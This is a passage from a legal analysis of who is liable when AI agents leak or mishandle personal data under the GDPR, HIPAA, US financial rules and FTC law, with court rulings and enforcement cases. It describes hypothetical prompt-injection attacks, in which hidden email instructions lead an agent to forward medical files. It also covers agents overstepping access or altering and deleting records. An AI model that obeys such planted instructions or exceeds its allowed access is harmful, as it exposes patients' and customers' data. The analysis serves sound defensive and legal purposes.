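*Data minimisation*, one of the basic principles, limits processing to the data that the purpose requires. An agent that accesses more than that therefore exposes the party responsible to the higher fine ceiling even if nothing leaks, while a breach of the security duty alone falls under the lower ceiling. In practice the difference may be small, because confidentiality is also a basic principle and authorities can treat a leak as a breach of both that principle and the security duty.

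The turnover is that of the whole economic group, so if the clinic belongs to a hospital chain with €2 billion in annual revenue, the ceilings are €40 million and €80 million. Fines must be proportionate and are usually much lower, and authorities must consider the protective measures the organisation had in place. Member states may exempt public bodies from fines. Spain does, so a public hospital there would receive only a formal finding of infringement.

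Authorities can also order an organisation to restrict or stop its processing. For a clinic that has replaced its receptionists with the agent, such an order could cost more than a fine.

### What a leak proves about security

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature of the processing. The Court of Justice has ruled on what follows when data leaks despite such measures.

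In July 2019, the Bulgarian press reported that attackers had broken into the national tax agency's systems and published personal data online. The leak affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her, although none of this had happened.

In December 2023, the court held in her case (C-340/21) that a leak does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. National courts have to examine the actual measures, and the controller has to prove that they were appropriate. The controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely because criminals caused the damage. The court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage if the national court finds the fear well founded.

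Who bears the burden of proof matters more for AI agents than for older systems, because the patient cannot know what the agent could open or which tools it had, while the clinic and the vendor can find out. If the agent kept no useful logs, the clinic lacks the evidence it needs, which helps the patient. In *M.D. Anderson*, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit put the burden of proving a disclosure on HHS.

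The clinic would have to persuade a Spanish court that its precautions against prompt injection were appropriate, and the AEPD's guidance gives the patient a useful argument. It describes a "Rule of 2", a simple minimum standard borrowed from browser security. An agent may have any two of the following three features, but should not have all three without further protection:

- it handles material from outside that may be hostile;
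- it can reach sensitive information;
- it acts automatically, for example by sending emails.

The clinic's agent had all three features. The AEPD describes almost the same configuration, an agent that answers incoming emails with unrestricted access to sensitive files, and says nobody should allow it. The clinic could have removed one feature by requiring a person to approve each outgoing email or by denying the agent access to medical files.

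The Rule of 2 is not law, and the AEPD presents it only as a starting point that leaves out other data protection duties, such as accuracy. A clinic might show that another method it used worked as well. But one that ignored the rule and did nothing comparable would struggle to convince a court that its measures were appropriate.

### Compensation for patients

Article 82 gives people a right to compensation from a controller or processor for harm caused by a GDPR infringement, including non-material harm such as distress. This right is the largest difference between the GDPR and HIPAA.

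The controller is liable if it was involved in the unlawful processing. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. The vendor could be liable on both grounds, because Article 32 binds it directly and its agent acted outside the clinic's instructions. The patient can therefore sue the vendor without first establishing whether it became a controller under Article 28(10). A developer that only published the model's weights is not liable under Article 82 for this leak, because it never processed the patient's data.

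Either company can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, but the Court of Justice made that defence hard to use in *juris* (C-741/21).

A German lawyer told juris, which runs a legal database, to stop using his data for marketing, but its advertising leaflets kept arriving. When he sued, juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had failed to follow instructions. In April 2024, the court held that this was not enough. A controller must make sure that people working under its authority apply its instructions correctly, and it escapes liability only by proving that its own breach of duty did not cause the damage.

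The clinic might similarly point out that its standing instructions told the agent never to send files outside the clinic. The *juris* ruling concerns people who act under a controller's authority, so it does not apply word for word to an AI agent. But an employee at least understands what an instruction is, so it would be strange if a company were liable when an employee disobeys instructions but not when its software fails to follow them.

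The clinic's better argument is that it committed no infringement. In another case from December 2023 (C-667/21), the court held that liability under Article 82 depends on fault, which the law presumes and the controller can disprove. If the clinic can show that its security was appropriate and that it was not otherwise at fault, it may owe nothing. A company may therefore still owe less after replacing a clerk with software, which is the gap that Diamantis identified. The gap is smaller under the GDPR because the patient does not have to prove that the clinic was careless.

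#### What counts as damage

In *juris*, the court also held that an infringement alone is not enough for compensation. The claimant has to prove actual damage, although it can be slight.

Two cases about misdirected information show when fear or annoyance counts as damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), staff at a German electronics shop handed one customer's purchase and credit documents to another customer, and got them back within about half an hour. The court held in January 2024 that fear of misuse is not damage if it is purely hypothetical because the other person never learned what the documents contained. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew the applicant. The court held in September 2025 that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can be damage if the claimant shows that the disclosure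 caused them.

A Valencia patient whose results were emailed to another patient with the same surname has a claim much like the job applicant's if the other patient read the email. If the mail server rejected the message, the case looks more like the shop case. A patient whose file went to an attacker has good grounds for fear, since the attacker sought the data for some purpose.

Over-access is the hardest failure to turn into a claim, because the patient may not have noticed any effect or known that it happened. But EU patients have a better chance of finding out than American ones. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a Finnish case from June 2023, the court held that people can ask when and why an organisation consulted their data, even if only its own employees looked at it. If the clinic's logs show that the agent opened a psychiatric history to move a dental appointment, the patient can complain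 to the AEPD without proving any damage.

#### Who pays, and how much

Under Article 82, if the clinic and the vendor are both responsible for the same damage, the patient can recover the whole amount from either, and whichever pays can then claim a share from the other. The companies, not the patient, bear the risk that nobody can find the attacker. In California, the patient may collect less for distress if the jury blames a missing attacker.

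Individual awards tend to be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for someone whose only harm was losing control of data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook. A claim of that size is hardly worth bringing alone. But if each of the 483,126 patients in an exposure the size of Serviceaide's received €100, the total would exceed €48 million, more than many agent vendors could pay.

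### Enforcement and reform so far

As of early December 2026, no EU authority is known to have fined an organisation or issued a formal order against one over an AI agent's handling of personal data. The closest cases involve chatbots. In 2025, for example, Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis for using data, its privacy notice and its failure to check users' ages. The case did not involve a chatbot sending data through a tool.

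The lack of fines may simply reflect how long investigations take. Spain's authority has already received its first notification of a breach involving an agent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, expects more cases about agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, September 2026). On 4 December, the Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had agreed not to train models on private messages that their agents can access.

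Proposed amendments to the GDPR have not changed any of the rules discussed here. The European Commission put them forward in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package's changes to the AI Act are already in force. Member state governments agreed their position on the GDPR amendments only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

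The Commission's proposal would not have changed the definitions of controller and processor, or Articles 28, 32 and 82. Its most relevant change for agents was a narrower definition of personal data, under which an organisation would have no duties over information if it had no reasonable means of identifying the person. A vendor that receives only coded patient records could have used this definition to argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for *pseudonymisation*, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes.

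## Safeguards, supervision and record-keeping duties of financial firms

US financial regulators mostly hold the firm they regulate responsible and leave it to oversee its vendors. If a bank hires a vendor to answer customers and the vendor gives the job to an AI agent, the bank must still protect customers' data. HIPAA and the GDPR also bind many vendors directly, but under most US financial rules a vendor owes only what its contract with the firm requires. Banking regulators can still examine some of the companies that serve banks.

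A firm that uses an AI agent keeps its legal duties, but it is not liable for every mistake the agent makes. The rules on customer data and supervision require reasonable systems, so a careful firm may have complied even if its agent leaks data. The record-keeping rules are stricter because they require the records themselves, and a firm that loses them has broken the rules however careful it was.

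### Customer data

The three sets of rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act treat vendors in slightly different ways:

| Rules | Who must comply | What the firm must do about vendors | Compliance dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule (16 CFR 314) | Non-bank financial businesses, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers | Choose capable vendors, require safeguards by contract and reassess vendors periodically | 2003; most of the stricter duties since June 9, 2023 |
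| SEC Regulation S-P, as amended in 2024 | Brokers, registered investment advisers, investment companies, crowdfunding portals and transfer agents | Oversee vendors through due diligence and monitoring | December 3, 2025 for larger firms; June 3, 2026 for the rest |
| Banking regulators' security guidelines | Banks | Choose vendors carefully, require safeguards by contract and monitor them where the risk justifies it | 2001 |

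The FTC already required financial firms to choose vendors carefully and bind them by contract before it revised its rule in 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The revision added a duty to reassess vendors periodically. It also required firms to encrypt customer information, log what authorised users do, and limit those users to the information they need for their work.

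That last duty would seem to forbid excessive access, but the rule defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent, customer or "other person". HIPAA's access standard expressly mentions software programs, and the Safeguards Rule doesn't. A mortgage broker could therefore argue that its AI agent is not a person, so the rule doesn't limit its access. The argument is weak because the agent gets its access from an employee or a vendor, who can in effect open every loan file that the agent can.

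The Safeguards Rule is harder to apply to the model developer. It defines a service provider as a company that gets access to customer information by providing services directly to the financial institution (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), and the 2021 revision kept that definition. A developer that only processes prompts for the vendor provides its services to the vendor, so a mortgage broker has to rely on its contract with the vendor to control what the developer does. HIPAA, by contrast, would make that developer a business associate if the prompts contained protected health information.

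Regulation S-P uses almost the same definition. Its larger firms include investment advisers that manage at least $1.5 billion and most brokers with more than $500,000 in capital, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Mondaq's *New SEC Cybersecurity Rules Begin to Take Effect* reports that the SEC refused trade associations' request to postpone the compliance dates. A firm must make sure that its vendors protect customer information and tell it promptly about breaches, but it may do so without written contracts, because the SEC dropped its proposal to require them. A firm can arrange for a vendor to notify customers, but it remains responsible if the notices are not sent.

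Many firms seem to have done little of this for AI. In August, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms had clear policies on human oversight or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity.

### Two firms that answered for their vendors

Ascension Data & Analytics, a Texas company that analysed mortgage data, hired the vendor OpticsML to turn scanned mortgage documents into searchable text. OpticsML put the results on a cloud server without a password or encryption, where they stayed exposed for about a year. The files held names, Social Security numbers and loan details for more than 60,000 people, and dozens of outside computers accessed them.

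The FTC brought its case against Ascension in 2020, alleging that the company had not properly checked OpticsML's security before handing over the documents and had not required safeguards in the contract. Ascension settled by agreeing to run a security programme and undergo outside assessments every two years. It paid nothing, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the Safeguards Rule.

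The SEC can penalize firms that fail to protect customers' data. In September 2022, Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm agreed to pay it $35 million over such failures, without admitting or denying the findings. The firm had hired a moving and storage company that had no experience destroying data to dispose of thousands of old hard drives and servers. The movers sold many of them to another company, and some appeared on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The SEC's order also covered 42 servers that the firm lost while replacing equipment in local offices. The SEC said the failures put the data of about 15 million customers at risk, so the penalty was about $2.33 per customer. Two Morgan Stanley banks had already paid a $60 million penalty in 2020 to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, partly over the same disposals.

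Each regulator could identify a failure by the firm itself, so neither firm was liable merely because its vendor had done something wrong. Ascension had not vetted its vendor, and Morgan Stanley had chosen an unsuitable one and then failed to monitor it.

### A bank's agent emails a statement

Suppose a bank lets customers message a vendor's AI agent about their accounts. One customer asks for last month's statement. The agent emails it, with the account number, balance and transactions, to another customer with a similar name.

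The bank falls under the banking guidelines, so neither the FTC's rule nor Regulation S-P applies directly, but much the same questions would arise. If the bank bought the agent based on a demonstration and accepted the vendor's standard terms, its position resembles Ascension's. If it negotiated a good contract but never checked what the agent sent, its position resembles Morgan Stanley's. If it tested the agent with customers who share a surname, allowed it to write only to the address on the relevant account, and read the vendor's error reports every month, it has probably complied, even though an undetected fault still sent a statement astray.

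HIPAA can be harsher here, because a clinic can be penalized for its legal agent's violation even if the clinic was not at fault. The bank's customer may get nothing under these rules, because US courts have consistently held that individuals cannot sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Like the clinic's patient, the customer would need a claim under state law.

OpticsML's server was open for about a year, so an occasional check by Ascension might have found it in time to limit the damage. The bank's agent sends an email in a second, so monitoring can stop later wrong statements, but only a limit already in place can stop the first. Regulators should therefore give more weight to what the bank set up beforehand than the older cases suggest.

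The closest European counterpart is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other EU financial companies since 17 January 2025. Under the Act, a firm that uses outside technology services, which would normally include a hosted AI agent, remains fully responsible for complying with its obligations. The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the contracts must cover certain terms, including where the vendor stores data, help during incidents, and termination. Contracts that support critical or important functions must also give the firm the right to inspect the vendor. The Act goes further than the American rules by letting EU supervisors directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Most agent vendors are too small to be designated, but a large cloud company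 that hosts their models may be big enough. The GDPR applies alongside the Act, so a customer in the EU could still claim compensation.

### Which parts of an agent's work are business records?

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications they receive and copies of those they send, including internal ones, if they relate to the firm's business as a broker. Brokers must usually keep these records for three years. Rule 204-2, the equivalent for investment advisers, covers a narrower range of written communications, such as those about advice and orders, but generally requires advisers to keep them for five years.

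Neither rule mentions prompts or tool calls. The SEC and FINRA had set no retention requirements specifically for AI by August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), which reports on a panel assembled by a compliance technology company. The panellists said the existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

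Suppose a bank's brokerage arm uses an AI agent, and a client asks it why a fund has fallen. The firm must keep both the question, as a communication received, and the agent's answer, as a communication sent. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI*, notes that chatbot outputs can count as correspondence or as communications with retail or institutional investors, depending on who receives them.

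It is less certain whether the steps between a client's message and the agent's reply count as communications. The agent might look up the account, search the firm's research notes and write a draft. A database lookup is hard to call a communication because nobody receives it. If the agent emails a question to the research department, the email is plainly an internal communication. If it sends the same question to another AI agent, a broker could argue that this is an exchange of data between two programs, not a communication.

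An employee's prompt to an AI agent is also hard to classify under record-keeping rules. If a broker emails a human assistant, "Find out which clients hold this fund and draft a note to them", the firm has to keep the email. If the broker types the same words to an AI agent, they look partly like an instruction to a colleague and partly like a search. If they count as a search, firms that replace assistants with software will have fewer records, which would be an odd result for a rule meant to let examiners reconstruct what happened. Treating every prompt as a communication would require firms to keep a huge amount of trivial material, and it is hard to see why a search typed into an older database would then be exempt.

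The lawyers Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) say in *AI compliance* that whether AI output counts as a record depends on how a firm uses it. A draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be a record, while output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be. They think a firm would struggle to justify not capturing its chatbot's exchanges with customers, but that the case for capturing internal use is much harder to make. Some organisations keep internal exchanges outside the formal archive for longer than usual, in case a regulator later asks for them.

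A leak can also change whether an adviser needs to keep an agent's logs. Baker Donelson's *Regulation S-P June 3, 2026 Compliance Deadline for Smaller Investment Advisers* lists, among the records advisers must keep, each instance of unauthorised access they detect and what they did about it. An adviser may have had no duty to preserve an agent's tool calls before a leak, but deleting them afterwards would be reckless if they are the only account of how a client's file reached a stranger. FINRA's *GenAI*, the part of its 2026 oversight report on generative AI, suggests that firms may store prompt and output logs, and track which model version they used and when, as part of monitoring, but it does not address whether such logs count as required records.

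### When an agent deletes or alters a record

If an AI agent tidying a mailbox permanently deletes clients' emails that the firm had to keep, the firm has violated Rule 17a-4. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone meant to destroy them. The firm also cannot blame a storage vendor, because under the rule a broker remains responsible for records that an outside company keeps for it.

In 2019, employees of JPMorgan's brokerage arm ran deletion tasks on old electronic messages, believing that the archive would protect any the firm still had to keep. The archiving vendor had not applied the retention setting to one group of messages, and the firm permanently deleted about 47 million of them from early 2018. Regulators later asked for some of these messages in at least 12 investigations, and JPMorgan could not produce them. It paid the SEC $4 million in 2023. The case involved ordinary software,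 but an AI agent that misjudged which files were old enough to delete would put a broker in much the same position.

Brokers may store electronic records in either of two ways, both of which make it less likely that an AI agent will permanently alter or delete them. One is a format that nobody can overwrite or erase during the retention period. The other, which the SEC added in 2022, is a system with a complete audit trail, from which the firm can recreate the original record after someone changes or deletes it. Either should protect a client's email from an agent that has access only to the working copy. The risk is greater when an agent can change the archive's settings or when a message never reaches the archive.

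Alteration can be harder to notice than deletion. If an agent "corrects" the time on an old order to match the trade confirmation, nothing is missing and the file looks better than before. An audit trail should show the change and when it happened. It must also identify the individual who made the change, if applicable, but the rule does not specify what a firm should enter when no individual did. As at the clinic, an agent that shares an employee's login would make the log misleading.

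### Penalties for missing messages

From 2022 to early 2025 the SEC penalised dozens of firms for *off-channel* communications, meaning business messages that employees sent on personal phones, through texts and apps such as WhatsApp, where the firms could not preserve them. Finance Magnates reports that 16 Wall Street firms paid a combined $1.1 billion in 2022. Another 26 firms paid $392.75 million in August 2024, according to Seward & Kissel, and three of them got lower penalties for reporting themselves. In total the SEC brought 95 such actions and obtained $2.3 billion, about $24 million per action, according to its statement in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

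The SEC did not have to show that any missing message hid a fraud or cost a customer money. Morgan Stanley, one of the firms that settled in September 2022, agreed to pay $125 million. A week earlier, it had agreed to pay $35 million for failing to protect the data of 15 million customers.

An AI agent could create the same problem without anyone intending to avoid the archive. A broker might connect its agent to a text-message service to answer clients faster, but forget to connect that service to the archive. The archive would then be missing every text about an order, and the firm would not clearly know what its agent had told people. Employees who use personal AI accounts for work create a similar gap. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests training staff and giving them approved tools to reduce such use.

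These cases are a weaker guide to what the SEC will do now than the totals imply. In the same statement, the current commissioners said that the off-channel cases, together with some older ones about cryptocurrency and dealer registration, had identified no direct harm to investors. They also called the cases a "misinterpretation of the federal securities laws", as quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*. The SEC's rulemaking agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping rules, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. But the commissioners have not repaid any firms, and Holland & Knight (2025) notes that they refused to revise earlier settlements for firms that wanted the milder terms others got later.

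A broker that reads this as permission to discard its AI agent's messages is taking a risk. Rule 17a-4 still applies, and FINRA can bring its own cases. The SEC normally has five years to seek a penalty, so commissioners with different priorities could pursue a firm in 2030 for messages it failed to keep in 2026.

### Supervising an agent

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to supervise the people associated with it through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm has final responsibility for that supervision. An AI agent is not an associated person, so the firm cannot register, examine or discipline it as one. The rule still applies to the employees who set up the agent and to the business the agent conducts.

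FINRA has said since June 2024, when it issued Regulatory Notice 24-09, that its rules are technologically neutral. The notice applies to tools that firms build or buy. In it, FINRA also tells firms that use generative AI in their supervisory systems, for instance to review employees' emails, to address data privacy and the model's reliability. A broker that uses one AI system to check emails written by another must therefore supervise both.

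FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was its first to discuss AI agents. FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, take many steps that can be hard to trace, and unintentionally store or disclose sensitive data. It asks firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access, where a person should approve its actions, and how to restrict it. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on generative AI, describes the kinds of agents that brokers had begun to explore. They include conversational agents that draw on several internal systems to answer a request, which is the design most likely to send account data to the wrong person. The post states that it creates no new legal requirements.

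A quarter of FINRA's member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA's 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems and keep them out of systems for trading, payments and changing accounts. It also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

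These are still suggestions, and a broker can choose different controls without breaking Rule 3110. But the rule requires a *reasonably designed* system, and after December 2026 a broker will find it harder to defend an agent with unrestricted access and no usable log as reasonable. The SEC seems more concerned with attacks from outside. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the agency's examination priorities for fiscal 2027 include how firms defend against cyberattacks that use what the agency now calls "super intelligence".

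Firms commonly supervise brokers' correspondence by reviewing messages after they are sent, but this may work badly for an AI agent that sends many more of them. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails a day and misdirects one in a thousand, or ten a day. A supervisor who reads a random 1% of the emails will find a misdirected one about every ten days, by which time the agent will have misdirected about a hundred. Automatically checking each recipient's address before the email is sent would catch many more of these errors and cost the firm very little.

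If a broker sends the same material to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, FINRA Rule 2210 generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve it first. An AI agent that sends one notice to 500 clients would normally trigger that duty, but an agent that writes a separate answer to each client usually would not, however many clients it answers. In July 2026 FINRA proposed changes to how firms review retail communications, partly because of AI, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026).

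Narrow access is probably the most useful of FINRA's new suggestions for preventing leaks. Keeping an agent away from trading and payments protects clients' money, but the agent can still email a statement to the wrong person if it can read the account and send messages, the two abilities a customer-service agent is most likely to have.

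## Personal agents outside the sectoral laws

In the clinic and bank examples, an organisation chose the AI agent and gave it access, but a patient can also do this alone. Suppose one of the clinic's patients downloads their whole file into a personal agent, connects the agent to their email and asks it to find a specialist. A message with hidden instructions then causes the agent to forward the file to a stranger. The leak exposes the same diagnoses as in the clinic example, but HIPAA doesn't apply because neither the patient nor the company that provides the agent is a covered entity or a business associate.

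### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. The clinic's copy of a patient's file stays protected, but the copy held by the patient's AI agent does not, because the agent's provider works for the patient and not for the clinic.

Under 2019 HHS guidance, a clinic isn't liable for what an app does with records the clinic sent at the patient's request, unless the app works on the clinic's behalf. The clinic generally can't refuse such a request just because it distrusts the app's privacy practices.

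A model developer is a business associate under HIPAA when it processes a hospital's prompts, but not when a patient uploads the same data to its consumer app. Paubox, which sells secure email to health organisations, reports that the International Association of Privacy Professionals analysed five AI health products that appeared between January and March 2026: ChatGPT Health, Claude for Healthcare, Amazon Health AI, Copilot Health and Perplexity Health. The analysis treats all five as outside HIPAA when patients connect their own records. That may be too simple for Amazon, which owns a chain of clinics, because HIPAA would cover an agent that works for those clinics.

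Similarly, a bank must protect the financial data it holds, such as transactions, but not the copy that a customer's agent downloads. A company in the business of aggregating people's bank data generally counts as a financial institution under the FTC's Safeguards Rule. The provider of a general-purpose agent could argue that it isn't in that business, even if thousands of its users connect their accounts.

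### The 2026 amendments

The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 will let patients move their records out of HIPAA's protection faster and at lower cost. Providers and health plans will have 15 calendar days, instead of 30, to answer a patient's request for records, and may still extend the deadline once by 30 days, as Pennic reports. The longest lawful wait falls from 60 days to 45. Transfers to a personal health app will be free. Organisations must comply by July 19, 2027, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026).

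The amended rule defines a *personal health application* essentially as an app that the patient directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Patients have a right to receive their electronic records through such an app if the organisation can produce them in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). A personal AI agent could fit this definition, in which case being managed by the patient rather than a covered entity or business associate would both qualify it to receive the records and put it outside HIPAA.

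An agent that could fetch all of a patient's records would save some families a lot of work and might prevent a dangerous mistake. Kristen Valdes, who runs a health-data company, has had to use more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease, according to Health Data Management. Valdes also blames an incident in her daughter's care on systems that failed to share a warning against a treatment.

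But the agent would then hold in one place the records that 40 portals had held separately, so a single leak could expose all of them. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't limit disclosures to patients themselves, so an agent that requests all of a patient's records can usually get them. A person might request only last month's blood test because reading the rest is tedious, but an agent has no such reason to request less.

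Congress may extend similar protections to these apps. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would create HIPAA-like rules for health apps and wearable devices (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). The committee's version would require HHS to write rules on how the minimum necessary standard applies to information that companies use to train or operate AI models. Rules on operating a model could cover a personal agent that accesses more data than it needs. The committee also removed a requirement that health apps tell users HIPAA doesn't protect their data (Sahha, *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*). That seems a mistake, since many patients probably assume that medical records have the same protection everywhere.

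### The GDPR's exemption for personal use

In the EU, Article 2 of the GDPR exempts anything an individual does with personal data in a "purely personal or household activity". This covers a patient who connects an agent to a private mailbox to find a specialist, but not the agent's provider, because the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal activities (Recital 18).

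The exemption is also narrow for individuals. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU Court of Justice held that an earlier version of the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had described colleagues on a public web page. The court reached the same conclusion in *Ryneš* (2014) about a homeowner whose security camera filmed the street. A user whose agent posts a friend's messages publicly might therefore lose the exemption. The exemption does not cover clients' letters in a mailbox that a freelancer connects to an agent, so the freelancer is a controller for those letters, much as the clinic is.

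The provider's role is harder to settle. A provider that only carries out the user's instructions looks like a processor, but a processor normally acts for a controller under an Article 28 contract, and here the user has no GDPR duties. The most workable reading is that the provider still owes the duties the GDPR places directly on processors, including security under Article 32. The patient could then claim compensation if poor security let the hidden instructions succeed.

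Many providers do more than follow instructions. A provider that decides what its agent remembers and for how long, or uses conversations to improve its product, is a controller for that processing and owes a controller's full duties, including to people who have never used the agent.

When an agent runs entirely on a patient's laptop, using a downloaded model, the GDPR applies to almost nobody, because the patient is exempt and the developer receives no data. The patient may have better privacy in ordinary use, but has no company to claim against under the GDPR if the agent follows instructions in a malicious email.

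### Correspondents who never agreed

A mailbox contains other people's data as well as its owner's. If a friend writes to the patient about a cancer diagnosis, the agent may read the message, store a summary and later leak it, even though the friend never chose to involve an agent.

In its statement of 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission expresses serious concern about people who write to someone who uses an agent, because they probably don't know that the agent is reading their messages. Some companies had planned to train models on private messages but agreed not to. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and threatens further action where necessary.

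In the statement, the Commission is more cautious about health data and other sensitive categories, saying companies may use them for training only in full compliance with the GDPR. It has obtained commitments on this from several companies too, but discussions continue.

These commitments stop one secondary use of the messages. They don't settle whether the agent may read the friend's message in the first place, and the Commission limits its statement to training. Three questions remain open:

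- what legal basis a provider has for processing the friend's data, especially the diagnosis, for which the GDPR normally requires explicit consent or another specific exception;
- who must tell the friend, and how;
- who must compensate the friend if the agent leaks the message.

The first question depends heavily on the provider's role, because the duty to find a legal basis falls mainly on controllers. If the provider is only a processor for an exempt user, it can argue that nobody needs a legal basis for reading the message. If it is a controller, it needs one, and it can almost never get the friend's explicit consent before the agent opens the mailbox. A strict answer could make it unlawful for most commercial agents to read ordinary email, so regulators will probably look for a way to allow reading with tight limits on storage and reuse.

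Giving notice could be just as difficult. Woollacott reports that the Commission's September review of about 180 AI products found transparency issues in 72% of its supervision decisions. The companies behind those products could at least show a notice to their users, whereas a correspondent may never visit the provider's website. The GDPR excuses a controller from notifying people individually when this would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

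The statement names no companies and imposes no fine or order. It is still useful evidence for a correspondent who later sues, because a provider can't easily claim it never considered people in the friend's position.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, whatever kind of data they hold. Paubox leaves out this federal consumer law when it says that only the provider's privacy policy and state consumer law govern records that a patient in the United States gives to a consumer agent.

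A practice is *deceptive* if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. A provider therefore takes a risk if it promises that "your agent never sends anything without your approval." If hidden instructions can get an email past the approval step, the promise is false, whoever wrote the instructions. A promise of "reasonable security" is safer, because one leak doesn't show that the provider's security was unreasonable.

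A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC could apply this test even if the provider promised nothing. It has used the test against companies with poor security, although courts have limited how it does so.

The provider's best argument would be that the patient could have avoided the injury by not connecting a medical file and a mailbox to the same agent. This argument is fairly convincing if the provider gave a clear warning at the moment of connection, but much weaker if the warning was on page 30 of the terms or the provider advertised the agent for exactly this use. The balance of harms and benefits may also go against the provider, because checking with the user before emailing a medical file to a new address takes very little effort.

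The friend with cancer has a stronger case on avoidability than the patient, since the friend could not have kept the agent out of the mailbox. The FTC has protected people who weren't a company's customers before. In 2021 it brought an unfairness case against the maker of SpyFone, an app that let buyers secretly monitor someone else's phone. The comparison is limited because an email agent isn't built for spying.

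Victims can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. The agency can obtain an order that controls the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. Some state laws go further, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which restricts how companies collect and share health data that HIPAA doesn't cover and lets people sue.

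### The Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC can seek a penalty for a first violation of its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer *personal health records*, which are electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and are managed by or mainly for the individual. When an outsider acquires readable health information from such a record without the individual's authorisation, the company must notify the individual and the FTC.

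The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule dates from 2009, but the agency had never enforced it before issuing *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021). In that statement, the FTC said that the rule covered many app makers and that a breach included a company's own unauthorised disclosures as well as hacking. The FTC withdrew the statement in 2026 through its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, but this didn't narrow the rule, because amendments in 2024 had already written the statement's main points into its text.

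The first case under the rule was against GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and lets users keep track of their prescriptions. GoodRx had promised not to share health information with advertisers. According to the FTC, it shared such information with Facebook, Google and others anyway, and in 2019 it uploaded to Facebook the contact details of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease, to target them with advertisements. In February 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The penalty was about three cents for each of the more than 55 million people who had visited or used its services since 2017.

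The second case, in May 2023, involved Premom, an ovulation-tracking app from Easy Healthcare. The FTC alleged that tracking code in the app passed health information to Google and the marketing company AppsFlyer, using event names that revealed what users were logging about their fertility. It also alleged that the app sent location and device data to two Chinese companies. Easy Healthcare agreed to pay a $100,000 federal penalty and a total of $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia.

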